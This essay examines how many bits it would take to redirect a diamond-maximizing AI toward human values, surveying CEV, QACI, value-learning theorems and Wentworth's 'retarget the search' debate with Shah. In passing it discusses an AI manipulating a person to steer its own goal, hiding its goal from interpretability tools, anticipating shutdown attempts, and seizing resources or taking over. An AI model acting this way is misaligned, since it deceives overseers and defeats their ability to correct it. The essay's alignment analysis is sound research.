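The low estimate comes from zookeeping and parenting. Zookeepers keep most animals alive by relying on what earlier keepers learned, without simulating the animals' cells. The author expects that an otherwise competent AI could care for one species after reading about 10 thick books on zookeeping and another 10 on veterinary medicine, around 100 megabytes of text in total. Parents need less formal instruction. A handful of good parenting books, perhaps 10 megabytes, can help them do noticeably better,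 so the author guesses that everything they have learned about raising children comes to 100 megabytes.

The author admits that a zoo is a low standard. It would still be much better than extinction, and people, unlike pandas, could explain to their keeper what was wrong. The estimate is for the information an AI would need at the start to safely learn the rest. The author suspects that a complete account of human values, in any usable format, would be "truly vast".

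Manuals can be short because their readers already know a lot. A parenting book doesn't explain what crying is, and parents can guess how a child feels because their brains are similar to the child's. The essay gives the AI similar background knowledge through a large language model that can predict how people would react to different conditions. It leaves the model out of the count because developers would build one anyway. So the range is for a conditional complexity, given a language model and a copy of the internet. It applies to Fowler's question if s contains something equivalent. For a diamond maximizer that had never learned about people, the edit would also have to supply the language model or a way of making one.

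One commenter thought that this relative figure, the information needed by someone who already has a snapshot of the internet, was much lower than the absolute one and much more relevant. The author suggests replacing most of the textbooks with a bibliography, which shows how much lower the figure could be. Suppose s contains a library of 100 million books. Naming one of them takes 27 bits, so a list of all 10,000 textbooks would take about 34 kilobytes instead of 100 gigabytes. The AI would still need to know what to do with the books, and the essay includes a program for translating between human concepts and the AI's own.

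These are one person's rough guesses, and the author asks others for theirs. Counting textbooks also measures how much people have written about a subject, which may be very different from how much an AI needs to know about it. The range is best treated as an argument that the information is finite, and roughly the amount that fits on a USB stick.

Arbital's article uses a counting argument to show that most strings don't compress, stating that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can shrink to 990 bytes. The actual fraction is far smaller, on the order of one in 10²⁴, because saving 10 bytes means saving 80 bits, and each bit saved halves the number of strings that can be compressed that far. This is a good reason to doubt any particular one-line formula for human values if nothing else supports it. But it can't show that no short description exists, because the count applies to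 strings chosen at random, and human values came from physics, evolution and culture.

A lenient standard for "aligned" would reduce the number of bits, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Take a specification of a million random bits, and suppose the AI is acceptable as long as no more than a certain fraction of them are wrong, wherever the errors fall. A standard result in information theory gives the share of the bits still needed as

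1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and e is the fraction of errors allowed. Allowing 10% errors cuts the specification to about 531,000 bits, but allowing 0.1% leaves about 989,000. If human values have to be 99.9% right, then, the tolerance saves hardly anything. Real values aren't random bits of equal importance, and a specification that could omit whole topics would save more.

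### Inherited drives and learned values

The genome estimate assumes that people can't be more complex than the instructions that build them. But people also learn from experience, so an adult's values might contain information that was never in the DNA.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, another forum essay, proposes that evolution controls motivation through a small number of narrow channels. This would give human values few dimensions and make them possible to learn from behaviour. The author uses a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on how many demonstrations a learner needs from an expert whose goal is a weighted combination of k features. The result is that

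m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough, where ε is the permitted shortfall, δ is the permitted chance of failure and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With a shortfall of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and a horizon of about 100 steps, a goal with 1,000 features needs about 21 billion demonstrations. With 10 features the figure is about 120 million.

The author concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed". But Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of samples that is sufficient, and a good learner might need far fewer. The calculation shows that a goal with few features comes with a better guarantee, but it doesn't show that a complex goal is impossible to learn.

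Commenters questioned whether the number of dimensions has much to do with complexity. One supported the essay with evidence from language models, where a single direction (a pattern in the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer) often seems to control whether the model behaves well or badly across many subjects. Another replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction works because the model already contains information about elephants.

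This is the difference between K(g′) and K(g′|s). In a model that passes along 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, a direction takes eight kilobytes. That is enough for someone who has the model, but anyone else also needs whatever weights give the direction its meaning. The commenter who had brought up the language models accepted the point and suggested a limit on the size of those weights. If a model with eight billion one-byte weights contains a decent approximation of goodness, that approximation takes at most eight gigabytes, and probably much less because the weights also encode many other things.

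Unlike the genome, such a model can be run in practice, so eight gigabytes is an upper bound that holds under a realistic time limit. It falls in the middle of the range from 100 megabytes to a terabyte. The estimate's weakness is that it assumes the model's concept of goodness is good enough for an AI to act on.

The same exchange also addressed whether a simple set of innate drives would make human values simple. One commenter compared the brain with an AI in training. An AI can learn complicated values even if the rule for rewarding it is simple, because its training data is complicated, and people could likewise learn complicated values from complicated lives. In terms of complexity,

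K(learned values) ≤ K(learning method) + K(reward rule) + K(experience) + (logarithmic terms).

The genome has to provide only the learning method and the reward rule. For a person, the last of the three quantities could be by far the largest, so the size of the genome doesn't limit what a particular adult values. The commenter thought human values were small enough to leave some of the brain's spare capacity free, but didn't think they were especially simple.

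The essay that used the genome as an upper bound partly avoids this objection. Its simulated people grow up in simulated societies, so they too learn from experience, and the author limits the bound to values that don't depend on history or social context. Ten gigabytes might therefore be enough to specify the values that people in any society would share. But the values of people alive today also reflect particular religions, laws, wars and families, and nothing would make the simulation reproduce these.

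The commenter who compared people with AIs in training added that, with unlimited computation, a few bits would be enough even for this information, since simple physical laws ultimately generated all the experience. This may be too optimistic. If history depended on many chance events, the program would have to record how they turned out or search an enormous number of histories for ours, and it would need some way of recognising ours. Under a realistic time limit, either the edit has to include the information or the AI has to get it from people and their records.

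### A short edit can be impossible to find

Suppose the right edit were only 100 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Someone who tested a billion per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the time. At the same speed, a 50-bit edit would take 13 days and a 60-bit edit about 37 years. The low estimate for human values, 100 megabytes, is 800 million bits.

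The search would be faster if many edits worked. Nobody knows what fraction would, but if it were one in a trillion, testing a billion edits a second would find one in about 17 minutes on average.

The search would be faster still if near misses scored better than complete failures. If you could check each bit separately, finding all 100 would take at most 200 tests. Training an AI is somewhat like this, because it repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction improves a score. Whether this could work for human values depends on how fragile they are. Yudkowsky has compared them to a phone number, where getting nine out of 10 digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The essay with the zoo comparison likens them instead to parenting, where a few mistakes are disastrous but most do limited harm. A search could improve gradually if values are like parenting,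 but it would get no sign that it was close if they are like a phone number.

There is probably no fast, general way to calculate how many bits must change. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if a string's time-limited complexity, the length of the shortest fast program that outputs it, is at least mildly hard to compute for typical strings. So if cryptography is secure, no fast method can reliably calculate this length, let alone find the program. The result is about random strings, and edits to AIs may have more structure that a search could use.

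A billion tests a second is a very generous assumption if each test requires building an AGI. The test also has to be extraordinarily accurate. If it passed one bad edit in a million, an exhaustive search through the 100-bit strings would produce about 10²⁴ false positives.

Anyone with a reliable test would already have an edit, at least on paper. Let T be a program that recognises acceptable instructions. Then "try every string in order until one passes T" is itself a program that outputs an acceptable s′, so

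retargeting cost ≤ K(T|s) + c.

With unlimited time, retargeting an AI therefore never takes many more bits than recognising one with the right values. With limited time, this edit would take too long to run, so it is as useless as the 100-state machine. A reliable T would still be valuable because it could supply the score for a faster search, but someone would first have to express what makes an AI's values acceptable in order to write it.

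## Can the edit point at human values instead of spelling them out?

An edit that states human values directly has to contain all the information in them, but one that refers to them can be much shorter, just as a street address is shorter than a description of everything in the house. Alignment researchers call such a reference a pointer. It identifies human values through something else, such as a particular person, a future conversation or a concept that the AI has learned. The complexity of value thesis doesn't rule out using a pointer.

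### What the complexity of value thesis covers

Arbital's article on the thesis considers an AI that has to do the right thing without taking advice or collecting more data about people after its programmers have finished it. Its goal must already contain everything it needs to know about what is good. According to the thesis, this is a large amount of information. The article supports this with claims about intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

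Intrinsic complexity means that values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to Arbital, treating a value such as freedom as a means to happiness, to shorten the list, works only for an agent with few options. An AI that cared only about happiness might give people slightly more freedom if it could do little else. With enough power, it would get more happiness by creating many brains and setting them all to maximum happiness.

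Single items on the list are hard to define too. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, programmers explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some corrections, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmers explain that relationships ought to be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. It has to keep asking because its earlier lessons don't contain the answers.

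Incompressibility is the claim that no elegant principle captures all this information. Arbital cites Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce human value to pleasure as one of the failed attempts.

Fragility concerns how much value is lost when a specification contains errors. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes and an AI receives only 950 of them. The AI might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it, because the missing 50 bytes could contain the requirement that somebody is conscious and experiences the good life.

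According to Arbital, truth-finding may have a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit and recognise poisonous snakes, and the same abilities later allowed people to work out general relativity. According to the thesis, values have no core like this, so an AI that behaves well on many moral problems may still fail on an unfamiliar one. But a diamond maximizer needs the truth-finding core anyway, so it can learn about people by itself. An edit that relies on this only has to give it a reason to care about what it learns.

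The article says that there is no simple "non-meta" solution. When a reader asked what that meant, the author replied that a meta solution adds a level of indirection. For example, the AI might ask people about ambiguous cases, or model what they mean by a request. The thesis doesn't rule out such solutions, but Arbital also lists it as an unsolved problem to find a simple rule that takes in observations of humans and outputs their true values.

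Another commenter thought even the goal of making diamonds would have to be specified indirectly. Even if everyone on Earth were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, the commenter argued, we still wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete definition of that goal. If this is right, whoever wrote s probably used a pointer already, and retargeting could mean changing what it points at.

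### Pointing at what people would conclude

Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for one family of pointers. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world w in this way:

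U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The definition stays one line long no matter how complicated the judgements are. But Fowler's automaton can't interpret the words, so the edit also has to specify who "I" is, what counts as a judgement and how the reflection proceeds.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. *normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another person campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, but would stop if a printout of their emotions showed bitterness towards people who wear them.

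To follow this pointer, an AI needs a model of each person that is good enough to predict such changes of mind. It also needs a rule for which changes count as improvements, since a skilled liar can change people's minds too. *Value Extrapolation*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, gives the example of wanting cake but wishing not to want so much of it. When extrapolating, the AI has to decide what to do with both wishes. CEV also covers many people, so it needs a way to combine their conclusions. Critics point to mathematical results showing that no method of combining preferences satisfies every reasonable requirement. One reply is that in practice you could scale everyone's utilities to a similar size and maximize the sum. That rule is short, but the choice of scale determines how much each person counts.

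In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write such a pointer precisely. His proposal uses a mathematical model of one person's brain, H, and an idealized computer with unlimited power, T. To define H, you record neuroimaging data and specify an exhaustive search for a model that explains it. The definition then describes what would happen if H could use T for as long as H liked. H might begin by creating a pleasant environment and some colleagues, and they could spend a very long time working out what should be done. The process ends by outputting a number, U, which the AI tries to maximize. U can depend on how the AI behaves because the people in this hypothetical world have enough computing power to simulate the AI and reward what they approve of.

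The AI never has to run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. Christiano hoped that an AI able to reason as well as we do would reach the same conclusions we do, for instance that torturing people is probably bad according to U.

A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post where Christiano summarised the idea, replied with a thought experiment. The neuroimaging data is replaced with a cryptographic hash, a code that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly reverse. The hash is long enough that only the real data fits, and an instruction is added to search for that data first. U is unchanged, and we still know that it disapproves of torture because we know the data came from a human brain. An AI that has only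 the formal definition can't work this out. The commenter suspected that raw brain data might be almost as opaque to an AI with limited computing power. Christiano had suggested that the AI could borrow the models people have of each other, or just ask, but the commenter doubted that it could ask useful questions before it had a usable model of a person.

Christiano later gave this worry as a reason to define utility differently, through predictions about people who live in the real world under the AI's protection. An AI that can gain power should already be good at such predictions. It may be bad at predicting people in unlikely futures, because gaining power doesn't require that.

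Even if an AI could calculate U, we might not like the person's conclusions. Commenters worried that someone with unlimited simulated company would procrastinate forever, and that small early decisions could have large effects on the result. If people's values are largely selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to favour them over the living. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that choosing a model involves moral decisions. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, which is a reason to leave it out of H. But being able to go hungry may also be part of why people sympathise with those who suffer. The edit has to include every such decision. Christiano didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

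QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), the scheme that Leake and Persson formalized, replaces the brain model with an event in the real world. A person receives a question as data, thinks about it for some time, and records an answer as data. The AI's goal then depends on what the answer would have been if the person had received a different question. One answer can supply the next question, so a chain of these hypothetical intervals can stand in for a very long period of reflection.

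The hard part is telling the AI where the question and the answer are. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a "carver" function, which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. The carver also returns one function that extracts the corresponding data from other worlds and another that replaces it with different data. In most worlds the extraction would return garbage, but the hope is that it would work often enough for the correct answers to outweigh the noise. The data itself is comparatively easy to identify, because a random string of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes long and the chance that another such string matches it is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

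If the people in the interval wanted diamonds, the same mathematics would produce a diamond maximizer. An s that used QACI could therefore need only a very short edit, perhaps just a new question, because s would already contain solutions to the hard problems of locating people and predicting their answers.

### Pointing at a user's instructions

Fowler's question allows "some other suitable target" besides human values, and following a user's instructions might qualify. The edit would then point at a person and what that person means by a request, so nobody would need to decide in advance what a good future looks like.

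People mean something much narrower than their words allow. In Arbital's example, a user who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink doesn't also want it to fill the galaxies with pink cars. To avoid this, the AI has to know what the user would object to, which requires some of the same information as human values. It doesn't need all of that information at the beginning, because it can ask. Some researchers think this makes an indirect goal much less fragile than an explicit one, since the user can correct a misunderstanding. That is true only if the AI accepts corrections, and an AI that maximized the literal content of its last instruction wouldn't accept them.

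Two ways of pointing an AI at the same person can also lead to very different behaviour. An AI that optimizes my long-term values might take power away from me now because it expects that to serve them better. An AI that does what I currently want it to do would leave me in charge, even when I was about to make a terrible mistake. A critic of the second approach compared relying on people's short-term preferences to giving an ape the control panel for nuclear missiles.

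### Referring to something the AI hasn't learned yet

Fowler's s may contain no facts about humans. The AI could start with only a general learning method and the definition of diamond, and learn about people after the automaton has built it. The edit then has to refer to something that doesn't yet exist in the AI.

Suppose instead that s consists of finished weights that already represent people. If the AI has learned 16 million concepts, 24 bits are enough to pick out the right one. An AI that has learned nothing has no concept to point to yet, so the edit needs a procedure for identifying the concept once it forms. This is the ontology identification problem again, applied to people instead of diamond.

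Identifying humans might not take many bits. A sequence of 50 DNA letters takes 100 bits to write, and one that occurs only in humans could identify our species to an AI that knows what DNA is. But the sequence would identify only human bodies, and the AI would still need to be told which facts about those bodies are human values.

Commenters on Christiano's proposal coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system that has the right goal but doesn't yet know what the goal requires. Before it works that out, such a system might destroy the people its goal is about while gathering resources, which are useful for almost any goal. One commenter expected the AI to realise early on that it should take over without destroying anything, and was more worried that, with realistic computing power, it wouldn't manage to do anything at all.

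Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied another problem with agents that learn their values while they develop, as children do. They may have an incentive to influence what they learn. Suppose an AI will ask a person tomorrow which of two goals to pursue. It expects to score 90 if the answer is A and 40 if the answer is B, and it thinks B has an 80% chance. If it leaves the person alone, its expected score is

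0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50.

The AI can expect 90 points if it manipulates the person into answering A. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. One way to make the AI indifferent here is to add 50 points whenever the answer is B, so that it expects 90 either way and gains nothing by interfering.

These mechanisms are mostly not specific to human values. If s already includes a way to learn from its surroundings what "diamond" refers to, the edit could reuse most of them. Otherwise, the edit has to add them.

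### Behaviour doesn't determine values

Even if the AI has found the people and can predict their behaviour perfectly, a short instruction such as "find the simplest goals that explain what they do, and pursue those" isn't enough. Mindermann and Armstrong show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person values it. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. The person's policy, π, is the complete list of what the person does in each situation, and it is all that observers see. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

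Take someone called Ann who has two possible actions, smoking and not smoking. She doesn't smoke in the morning, but she does in the evening. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for not smoking | Reward for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Picks the best action in the morning and the worst in the evening | +1 | −1 |
| Weak will, reversed | Picks the worst action in the morning and the best in the evening | −1 | +1 |
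| Full rationality | Always picks the best action | 1 in the morning, 0 in the evening | 0 in the morning, 1 in the evening |
| Full irrationality | Always picks the worst action | −1 in the morning, 0 in the evening | 0 in the morning, −1 in the evening |
| No values | Ignores rewards, abstains in the morning and smokes in the evening | 0 | 0 |

An AI that accepted the first explanation would help Ann stop smoking, while one that accepted the second would encourage her to smoke all day. Watching her for longer wouldn't help the AI choose the right explanation, because every row predicts the same behaviour.

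The reversal works for any person. Define −p as the planner that does with a reward function whatever p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the reversed pair always fits if the original does.

A preference for simplicity doesn't remove the bad explanations. Take the simplest pair that fits Ann. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function to get π, and then build any of the last three rows from π. For example, "always picks the best action" needs only a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ann does and 0 to everything else. So for each of those rows

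K(row) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c,

where c is the length of that short program. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate, and the inequality puts them within a small constant of the minimum. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, and reversing it again restores the original, so K(p, R) and K(−p, −R) also differ by at most a small constant. The proofs assume an ordinary programming language, in which operations such as "pick the highest number" are short.

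Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, though they don't prove this part. Their evidence includes the anchoring bias, where irrelevant numbers affect people's decisions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each choice was bias and how much was taste, and π doesn't contain that information. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how someone assesses their own values. If the reasonable pair takes 1,000 extra bits, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for every bit makes it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than a degenerate one. Observing more behaviour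 wouldn't change that ratio.

The AI therefore needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which state what kinds of reward are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't come from observation alone. They don't offer a finished set, but existing methods supply examples. Many assume that people are noisily rational, so the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. Under that assumption, Ann's regular evening cigarette shows that she values smoking in the evening, and any consistent mistake is misread as a preference. Other methods include specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another starts from noisy rationality and adapts its model of the planner to the data. Mindermann and Armstrong see "no reason for despair", because a few minimal assumptions and enough data might determine the rest. In that case, the assumptions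 could take up very little of the edit.

People judge one another's values every day, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that humans share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. An AI could perhaps use those assumptions. It can predict what Ann's friends would say about her, so the edit could tell it to attribute to Ann the values that her friends would. This is also a normative assumption, but a short one. However, people's assessments change with their history and with how someone presents the issue, so the edit has to say whose assessment counts and under what conditions. CEV's idealized reflection was supposed to answer those questions.

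Another response is to look inside the brain. The theorem represents a person only as a list of actions, but two explanations of the same actions can describe different mechanisms. One proposal identifies human values with mental representations that encode the brain's estimates of how rewarding things are. If Ann's brain contains a plan to stop smoking and a separate craving that defeats it, the "no values" row is wrong about her brain. Looking inside the brain rules out many bad explanations, but it doesn't settle whether the plan or the craving represents her values, so some normative assumption is still necessary.

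A reward function may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out the "thick semantic content" of human values, and that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. For example, a number between −1 and 1 may not express all of Ann's reasons for wanting to stop.

### Would the AI already have the right concept?

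All of this would matter less if the AI formed a good concept of human values by itself. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. He reasons that a small summary of a system usually contains everything about it that affects distant things. For example, you can predict where a thrown ball will land without knowing the position of each atom, and any efficient learner should discover the same shortcut. If human values are such a concept, the edit can refer to the concept's location in the AI instead of defining it. Connecting the concept to the AI's decisions, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search, is a separate task.

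If the AI lacks the concept, the edit must build it from concepts the AI has. Suppose the AI has no concept of a human but knows about feathers and walking on two legs. "Featherless biped" picks out humans, but it also picks out a plucked chicken, so the edit has to exclude chickens and any other non-humans that fit the definition. At 24 bits per concept, a definition made from 50 concepts takes 1,200 bits plus the bits needed to combine them, which is still short. But it is hard to know that the list of exceptions is complete, especially when a powerful AI is looking for the outcome that scores highest.

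Diamond is a good candidate for a natural concept because its structure affects how it behaves in almost any setting. Human values are a more doubtful candidate. One critic of Wentworth's 2025 update on his research plan accepted that natural abstractions exist but made an exception for concepts that depend on the architecture of a particular mind, such as love, humour and probably consciousness, which might come more naturally to humans than to an AI. The critic also argued that the way our values develop as we learn and reflect depends on how our minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind could start with the same values and extend them differently. It would need an indirect specification such as CEV, and the critic didn't expect an AI to form that concept unless someone taught it.

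The first half of this objection is weaker for an AI that learns from human writing. Love and humour affect what people do and say, so representing them helps a system predict people, even if it has no sense of humour. The second half is harder to answer because human writing contains many examples of what people find funny or cruel, but few of what they would conclude after a thousand years of reflection. Wentworth himself expected the natural abstraction part to basically work, but gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary reward training plus some iteration would be enough to align an AI.

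Even a concept that is good enough today may not stay that way. An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask you if animals have souls. A plain yes or no would be misleading, because the altruist's real concern is probably closer to whether animals can suffer. To be helpful, you have to translate the question into concepts the altruist doesn't have. An AI faces the same situation, called the pointer resolution problem, when its goal refers to a crude concept that it later replaces with better ones.

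Pointing at human values is likely to be a severe problem with a diamond maximizer. A learning system represents things only as accurately as its training requires, and an AI that makes diamonds needs to understand people mainly as suppliers, customers or obstacles. If the edit directs it at its rough concept of what people want, it might behave well for a while. As it learns more, that concept could split into what people ask for, what they choose, what gives them pleasure and what they would endorse on reflection. Choosing among these four takes only two bits of information, but the edit has to include those bits before anyone knows what the options will be.

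Armstrong's later work on concept extrapolation addresses this. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he discusses how an AI might sensibly extend a concept such as "mass" after learning special relativity, or "hot dog" after seeing an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. The old concept of mass has at least two successors in relativity: rest mass, which stays the same at any speed, and relativistic mass, which increases as an object moves faster. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient because both give the same predictions. But an AI that has to choose between what people ask for and what they would endorse on reflection will act differently depending on its choice.

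Another possible remedy is to make the goal part of training from the beginning, so that the AI has a reason to refine its concept of human values as it becomes more capable. The developers would then need a training signal that already represents those values well, and they had hoped the pointer would save them from writing much of that. They would have to change how the AI learns as well as what it pursues.

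A reply to the 2025 objection was that an AI with a brain like ours would be more likely to have a concept of human values, but its designers wouldn't necessarily find it any easier to make the AI's goal refer to that concept. A diamond maximizer might understand human values very well and use that understanding only to predict who will try to switch it off.

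## Is there a separate part of the program that holds the goal?

If a diamond maximizer represents human values but uses them only to predict people, the edit has to connect that representation to its decisions. This could take very few bits if the AI has a goal slot, a separate part of the program that holds its goal. The clearest example is an agent whose designers wrote the goal down separately. Soares expects the first minds people build to lack a goal slot, and it is hard to tell from a trained network's weights whether it has one.

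### An agent whose goal is one term in a formula

AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, makes all its decisions by one short formula. Let a policy, π, be a complete plan for responding to anything the agent might observe. In a simplified form, AIXI follows the policy that maximizes

sum, over programs q, of 2^(−length(q)) × u(q, π).

The sum covers every program q that would have produced the agent's observations so far. Each program is a hypothesis about the world, and a hypothesis that is one bit longer counts half as much. In the standard version, u(q, π) is the total reward the agent would receive by following π if q were true.

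To give AIXI another goal, you only need to replace u. The world model (the sum over programs), the weights that favour short hypotheses, and the maximization that does the planning all stay the same. Writing the new u still involves ontology identification.

AIXI's formula separates the goal cleanly from the rest partly because AIXI never takes shortcuts. It reconsiders every policy at each step, so it has no habits or rules of thumb that suited the old goal but would work badly for the new one. An agent with limited computing power needs shortcuts, and these may depend on its goal.

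One forum commenter suggested building a practical approximation of AIXI that could use a language model as a tool. It would keep the explicit slot for a utility function, so making a diamond maximizer would be extremely easy. The commenter proposed filling the slot with something like "work out what people want, then optimize that".

### Redirecting a search inside a trained network

Training a network doesn't label any of its parts u. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes finding an equivalent part and changing it, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". This strategy depends on very good interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a network's internal numbers represent.

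Wentworth assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has an internal concept for an acceptable target. This target might be human values, what the user intends, imitation of humans, or corrigibility, which is a willingness to accept correction. Wentworth also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, one that can take in any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it.

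With suitable tools, you would find the model's concept of human values and its search process, then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. Describing this edit would take about as few bits as any retargeting could, since it only has to specify two places in the weights and how to connect them.

Wentworth thinks the AI may have no single concept that fits, in which case you would have to compose the target from concepts it does have. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" will be easier to express this way than "human values". He also thinks you would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming, in case a misaligned AI emerged before you intervened.

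Alignment researchers distinguish inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers chose, from outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that is safe for it to adopt. Wentworth claims that his strategy completely eliminates the inner problem, because the developers set the goal directly. It leaves the outer problem unsolved, so he wouldn't want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He also wants the AI to be competent enough to handle changes in its ontology, since otherwise the goal might lose its meaning.

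Commenters thought he had underestimated deception. An AI that wanted to keep its goal could try to disguise it from the tools. One suggested remedy is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that they detect a goal before the AI can hide it. Another commenter worried that an AI's own intentions might be especially hard to read. You can find many concepts by showing a network examples and seeing what becomes active, but you can't show it a picture of its own intention.

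Wentworth argues that training will produce a general-purpose search because training favours compact solutions. A solution that uses fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more of the network's possible settings implement it and training is more likely to find it. For a wide variety of tasks, a single general planner needs fewer parameters than many specialised ones. Planning problems also break down into smaller planning problems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, you might look for a route to Sacramento and then a route from there to Seattle. A planner that accepts any start and destination can use the same machinery for the whole trip and each part of it.

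*Searching for Search*, another forum essay, is more cautious. It points out that researchers can give clear examples of search but don't know what the general category includes, and that they know very little about which algorithms neural networks learn. If so, someone following Wentworth's strategy might not recognise the search process even with excellent tools. Wentworth still includes the strategy in *The Plan* (2023), where it follows a stage of clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction.

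### Heuristics that suit only one goal

Rohin Shah of DeepMind called the strategy an interesting baseline but thought its assumption about search would probably be false for the systems people care about. An AI that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare 10 plans, or a million, and pick the best, but then most of the work is deciding which plans to consider.

Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of information. Comparing a million candidates provides only 20 of those bits, so the part of the AI that proposes the candidates has to provide the other 312. Suppose that part has learned to propose only good ways of making diamonds. If you change only how the AI ranks the candidates, to favor human values, you get whichever diamond-making plan is best for people, which may still be terrible.

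A commenter who mostly agreed with Shah thought the ranking was still worth controlling. If the quality of the candidate plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. That is a large improvement, provided the AI can tell good plans from bad ones before trying them.

Shah made a similar point about A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path between two places. For each place it could explore next, A* adds the distance travelled to get there to an estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the place with the lowest total. The estimate comes from a heuristic, an imperfect rule that saves work. If you change the destination but not the heuristic, A* will explore in the wrong direction. Shah expected a much more powerful search to need much more specialised heuristics, and he didn't see how anyone would replace them.

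Wentworth replied that an AI can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, with length

√(x² + y²)

for an exit x squares east and y squares north. An exit three squares east and four north gives an estimate of 5. If the exit moves to six east and eight north, the same formula gives 10. Walls can only make the journey longer, so the estimate is never too high, and under that condition A* is guaranteed to find a shortest path. Retargeting this search takes only the new coordinates, or 20 bits in a maze of a million squares.

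He added that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, it helps a busy person to start by finding a gap in the calendar, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. A diamond maximizer would presumably have many heuristics like this, about how to raise money or avoid breaking machinery, and they would still be useful after a change of goal, but its sense of which industrial processes are promising might not be.

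Shah and Wentworth had been imagining different kinds of AI. Shah had pictured an AI that was a single search with a fixed goal. He saw no reason for training to keep that goal replaceable, because heuristics built around it would make the search faster. Wentworth had pictured an AI that repeatedly calls a search procedure on problems it sets for itself. Shah objected that the important part of such an AI is whatever decides which problems to set. He asked why training wouldn't already have replaced that part with a fixed concept of reward, if the AI would still work well with a fixed concept of human values in its place.

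Wentworth's answer was to redirect only the outermost call of the search. On the trip to Seattle, the outermost call is to reach Seattle, and reaching Sacramento is an inner call along the way. If you change Seattle to Denver in the outermost call, the search will choose new intermediate stops, but it can't do that if you set every call to Denver. Shah accepted that a trained AI could plausibly have this design, and he saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search in a minor role.

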